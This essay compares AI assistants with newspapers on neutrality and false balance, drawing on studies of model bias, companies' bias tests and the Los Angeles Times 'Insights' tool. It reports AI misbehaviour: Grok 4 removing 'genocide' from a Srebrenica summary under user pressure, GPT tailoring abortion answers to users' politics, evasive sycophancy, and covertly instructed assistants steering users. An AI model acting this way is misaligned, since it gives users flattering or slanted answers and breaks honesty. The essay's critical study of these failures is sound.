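When the *Los Angeles Times* reported in 1992 that sceptics doubted human-caused warming, its readers couldn't ask how many sceptics there were. A user can ask an assistant, and a good reply corrects the false balance within a minute. But the user has to suspect that something is missing, and someone misled by a balanced answer has no particular reason to suspect it.

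Follow-up questions can also make an answer worse. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica, and two international courts have found that this was genocide. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) describes a user who asked xAI's Grok 4 to revise a summary of the killings. By the third turn, the user had said that others wanted "more neutral language" and had asked the model to present the genocide as an open question. The model removed the word "genocide" from the title and presented the legal finding as one perspective among others. Across all the models in the study, this kind of pressure was the most common trigger for failure.

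Models did better in a study of scientific questions. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), none of three models moved toward false balance when users sounded sceptical about the science, and one, Meta's Llama, asserted the scientific consensus nearly three times as often. The comparison is loose because the models and subjects differ. The requests also differ, since the sceptics disputed a fact, while the user who asked about Srebrenica appealed to neutrality, which companies train their models to respect. Reporters also put neutrality ahead of plain description when they dropped the word "torture" to avoid taking sides.

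Privacy has a clear benefit, since a gay man in Kampala can ask an assistant whether the state should imprison him without signing a letter to the editor. But privacy also makes it unlikely that anyone else will see a bad answer. Newspaper readers, by contrast, can discuss the same article, and Ida B. Wells could compare the *Times*'s account of a lynching with her own.

An assistant can also give different people different answers, whereas a newspaper couldn't print one editorial for its liberal subscribers and another for its conservative ones without somebody noticing. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) asked models about abortion while varying the political identity of the user. Most of the models usually refused to take sides. The exception was GPT, which gave strongly liberal users answers firmly in favour of abortion rights, while its answers to strongly conservative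 users averaged out near the middle. OpenAI's rule that defaults shouldn't drift with "vibes" forbids this behaviour, but an individual user has no way to detect it. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 11 models and found that their political neutrality also shifted with the language of the prompt.

Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't persuade anyone without producing text, so outsiders can audit it by sending it the same prompts repeatedly. This partly makes up for the fact that its answers, unlike a newspaper's pages, aren't public. But auditors find only the differences they think to look for, and they have to pretend to be the users.

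### Arguments on request and hidden instructions

An AI assistant will write an opinion article at a user's request, which a newspaper won't do for a reader. Under the evaluation standard described in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), writing the article counts as neutral behaviour and refusing counts as a failure. Because users can ask for one side of an argument, they lose less when the default answer is balanced. A libertarian, for example, can ask for her main argument at full length if she finds that OpenAI's sample answer on taxing the rich leaves it out. Anthropic's demanding goal for such requests is that people who hold a view should recognise and support the model's account of it.

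The benefit goes to the person who asked. Anyone who later reads the essay may not know it was requested, and the Srebrenica summary was evidently meant for other readers. A newspaper labels its opinion pages, but text copied from an assistant has no label unless the user adds one. So this difference weakens the case for giving verdicts to users, but it also makes the assistant responsible for the facts in text that reaches other people. OpenAI handles this sensibly in its Stalin example, where the one-sided essay still mentions the millions of deaths.

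Hidden instructions from developers are harder to defend. Anthropic applies its neutrality standards on its own platforms, but says businesses building on Claude may configure the model to reflect their own values. OpenAI encourages developers to follow its transparency principles but doesn't require them to, reasoning that people can always use ChatGPT instead. Newspaper owners have also changed their papers' politics, but readers could at least see who owned the paper and compare its new editorials with old ones.

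Some hidden changes are easy to spot. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The covert instructions in the basic income experiment were far subtler, but users exposed to them were still slightly more likely than other users to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. These differences were between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations. Both groups sent about the same number of messages and trusted the assistant about equally.

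Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion carries a commercial cost, which is probably true of a general assistant but may not be true of a specialised one. People in the experiment were protected because moral questions came up rarely. If a religious charity or an animal rights group built an app for discussing ethics, its users would raise moral questions constantly and wouldn't have that protection.

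### The *Los Angeles Times* adds another side

A newspaper has already tried using AI to balance its opinion pieces. On 3 March 2025 Patrick Soon-Shiong, the owner of the *Los Angeles Times*, introduced "Insights", a tool that added AI-generated notes to them. He said in a letter to readers, quoted by CTV News, that "providing more varied viewpoints supports our journalistic mission". Most readers who commented on the announcement disliked the idea.

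The columnist Gustavo Arellano had written on 25 February about Anaheim, a city near Los Angeles that had removed Ku Klux Klan members from its council a hundred years earlier. Under the heading "different views on the topic", the tool added a note saying that local accounts sometimes explained the Klan of the 1920s through "white Protestant culture" and social change, "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". Another note cited critics who said that dwelling on the Klan distracted from Anaheim's modern diversity. TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK* reports that no editor reviewed such notes before publication. Ryan Mac, a *New York Times* reporter, pointed them out on social media, and some readers cancelled their subscriptions, according to UTS (2025). The paper removed the notes from the column the day after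 the launch.

Hector Becerra, the paper's managing editor, later said that people had misread the note and that it "did not defend the KKK". In TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter*, Arellano similarly complains that other outlets left out the last four words. They are right about the sentence, which ends by criticising the local accounts for playing down the Klan, and a careful historian could have written something like it.

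The problem was mostly where the note appeared. A column had called the Klan a case of white supremacy, and the page then offered "different views", so readers would naturally take whatever followed as the other side. Listeners had similarly taken the BBC's invitation to Philip Foster as a sign that climate scientists were divided. The tool apparently added opposing views to opinion pieces without first checking whether a piece had one worth supplying. It was still running in mid-April, when Euronews (2025) found it attached to a law professor's column on how Democrats could win back working-class voters. Opposing views are useful there because the column takes one side of an unsettled political argument.

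The episode also shows the value of a newspaper's public accountability. Soon-Shiong had put his name to the tool, Becerra had to discuss it with his staff, and Arellano could answer it in his next column. This happened because thousands of people could see the same paragraph. If an assistant had given the same account of the Klan to one schoolboy in Anaheim, no reporter would have posted it and no editor would have removed it. A newspaper can print a correction for much the same readers who saw the mistake, but a company that fixes its model seldom tells the people who received the old answer. Critics can argue with a published rule such as the Model Spec, but no named person has to defend a particular reply.

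### How models avoid moral questions

Reporters who quote both sides at least tell readers what the sides are, but AI models sometimes don't. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) examines model replies that neither agreed nor disagreed with posts from a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions. The models often discussed only the least disputed part of a post, and Google's Gemini did this most. Some replies comforted the user instead of assessing the opinion, and GPT-5 also asked questions that changed the subject. The paper calls this "evasive sycophancy". Such a reply gives the user neither the answer nor the arguments, so it fails both OpenAI's rule for contested questions and its rule for settled ones.

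Whether an AI assistant avoids a moral question can also depend on chance, whereas every copy of a newspaper edition carries the same editorial. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) gave GPT-4o a version of the trolley problem, in which one person must die to save five, a thousand times. The replies favoured the sacrifice 303 times, opposed it 207 times, and committed to neither 490 times. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be more consistent. But *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that adding a negation to one dilemma raised American commercial models' apparent endorsement of the act from 40 to 98 percent. Those figures are upper limits because the scoring forced each reply into one of two categories, but such a large change is hard to explain by scoring alone.

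Neutrality rules don't address inconsistency in an assistant's answers. Even if OpenAI classifies a question correctly and writes a good rule for it, users may still get a verdict, a survey of opinions or a change of subject depending on how they phrase the question.

### Whether the companies' tests would catch false balance

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias. Applying these tests to the note about the Klan would be a useful way to check them.

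OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic phrased five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model grades every reply for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. The worst of the older models scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 percent. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies showed any political bias, partly because people seldom ask slanted political questions.

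The five faults do not include false balance. A reply could give the Klan's apologists equal room without losing marks for uneven coverage, while one that condemned the Klan outright might lose marks for stating an opinion. OpenAI does limit the fault of uneven coverage to subjects where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so a grader with good judgment would avoid this mistake. But the grader is an OpenAI model, and OpenAI guided it with sample answers written to illustrate the Model Spec. If the company has wrongly classed a question as contested, an answer that treats it as contested will probably pass.

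Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make opposite requests, such as essays supporting each party's healthcare policy, and measures whether the model helps equally well with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Anthropic's two models 95 and 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. This is a good test of impartiality on contested subjects, and it would expose an assistant that wrote a good essay for one party and a weak one for the other. But it measures only symmetry, so a model that argued equally well for and against segregation would get full marks. A model that declined both requests might also do well. *Clash of Languages*, which borrows the method, gives "symmetric help or symmetric decline" the same grade, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a second grader, sometimes passed replies that seemed neutral but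 hadn't engaged with the request. Anthropic counts refusals separately, which catches the most obvious cases.

Another measure in the same test would reward false balance. Anthropic records how often a model acknowledges opposing views, for example with sentences beginning "however" or "although", and treats a higher rate as better. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 46 percent. Such a sentence is usually a good sign in an answer about gun control, but one added to a column about the Klan embarrassed the *Los Angeles Times*.

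In the largest public study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI replies on 20 divisive issues. By Stray's test of maximum equal approval, a reply with one paragraph for each side did best on 60 percent of the issues. Liberals and conservatives approved of it almost equally, and their approval was less than 10 percent lower than for replies taking their own side. Among conservatives on abortion, it was 26 percent lower. A few participants objected that the balanced replies treated a one-sided matter as two-sided, including one who wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

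That participant was probably wrong, since reasonable people do disagree about vouchers, but no one could have learned this from the approval scores. They measure whether each side feels fairly treated, and a segregationist in 1955 would have felt fairly treated by an answer that gave him half the space. Stray and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing only disputes over values that divide the public, and they leave out questions such as whether the climate is changing. This is reasonable for their purpose, but public disagreement is a poor guide to which moral questions are open.

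In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) come closest to a newsroom's own standards. They interviewed senior journalists, officials and intelligence analysts, and used the answers to design a procedure that classifies each prompt by type, such as factual, loaded or normative, and applies a different neutrality test to each type. They score factual accuracy separately, which reveals a difference that a single "objectivity" score would have hidden. In May 2026, 91 percent of ChatGPT's replies were free of false claims but only 75 percent passed the neutrality test, while the figures for Claude were 59 and 82 percent.

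Checking facts claim by claim wouldn't catch the note about the Klan, because some local accounts do describe the Klan that way. The closely related standard in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* might, since it is the only one of these measures that lists false equivalence between strong and weak evidence as a failure. But that rule applies only to evidence. On "should" questions, the same standard requires "balanced presentation without steering", so a model that plainly answered no to "Should slavery be legal?" would fail unless the full procedure contains an exception.

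Companies have a reason to measure political lean first. In July 2025 the White House required AI systems bought by the government to be "ideologically neutral", and Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's test in the context of the Trump administration's campaign over "woke AI". Users also complain about lean. According to Harrison (2025), both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in popular models' answers. Hardly anyone complains that an assistant was too balanced. The reporters Tuchman studied quoted both sides under similar pressure.

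Finding false balance requires a test with an answer key. The Srebrenica study used court judgments as its key and checked whether the model kept to them. *UDHRBench* (2026) does something similar for moral questions by comparing four models' replies with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The models rarely endorsed a violation outright. More often, they used neutral or scientific-sounding reasoning to reach conclusions that the Declaration forbids, such as citing group differences to justify unequal medical care. The clearest failures involved Articles 4 and 5, which prohibit slavery and torture, although the Model Spec's human rights exception should be easiest to apply there. An answer key can be wrong, and somebody has to choose it, but critics can dispute that choice more easily than one hidden in a grader's idea of a "legitimate" viewpoint.

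### Whether greater reach calls for more neutrality

One view is that a company whose assistant speaks to a billion people should keep its moral opinions to itself. If OpenAI wrongly told everyone that euthanasia was murder, or that opposing it was cruel, it could shift opinion in many countries at once, and the experiments suggest that people would often not notice the influence. Lyu and colleagues warn that companies could engage in "moral engineering" without meaning to. Assistants also seem to lose little approval by staying neutral.

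The opposite view is that an assistant's wider reach makes false balance worse. An assistant that presented segregation as a matter of opinion would mislead schoolchildren everywhere, whereas a newspaper that did so misled only one city. The children might also trust the assistant more because it seemed to have no stake in the matter.

The arguments about freedom to think and false balance mostly apply to different questions. The argument about freedom to think is persuasive on euthanasia, where presenting both sides isn't false balance. It has little force on slavery, because a correct verdict harms nobody's freedom to think, and there the argument against false balance is persuasive. The two conflict only where people disagree about whether the question is open, as with prison for gay sex or the treatment of farm animals.

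For those questions, the evidence gives some support for caution. Conversations arguing for a position mostly changed people's views a good deal, while the reader experiments on false balance found small to medium effects on what people believed about expert opinion. A mistaken verdict may therefore do more damage per conversation than mistaken balance. A balanced answer also shows the user the better argument, as it would have shown a Southern reader in 1850, provided the assistant states that argument at full strength. But the people harmed by mistaken balance are often those the question is about. Protecting other users from OpenAI's opinions is little comfort to a man who asks whether he deserves prison for loving another man.

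The numbers also make the comparison look more exact than it is. The persuasion experiments mostly used chatbots told to change people's minds, and an assistant that states a view once and moves on might have much less effect. The experiments on false balance dealt with factual questions about vaccines and economics. None of these studies measured whether a balanced answer to a settled moral question made people less sure of the settled view.
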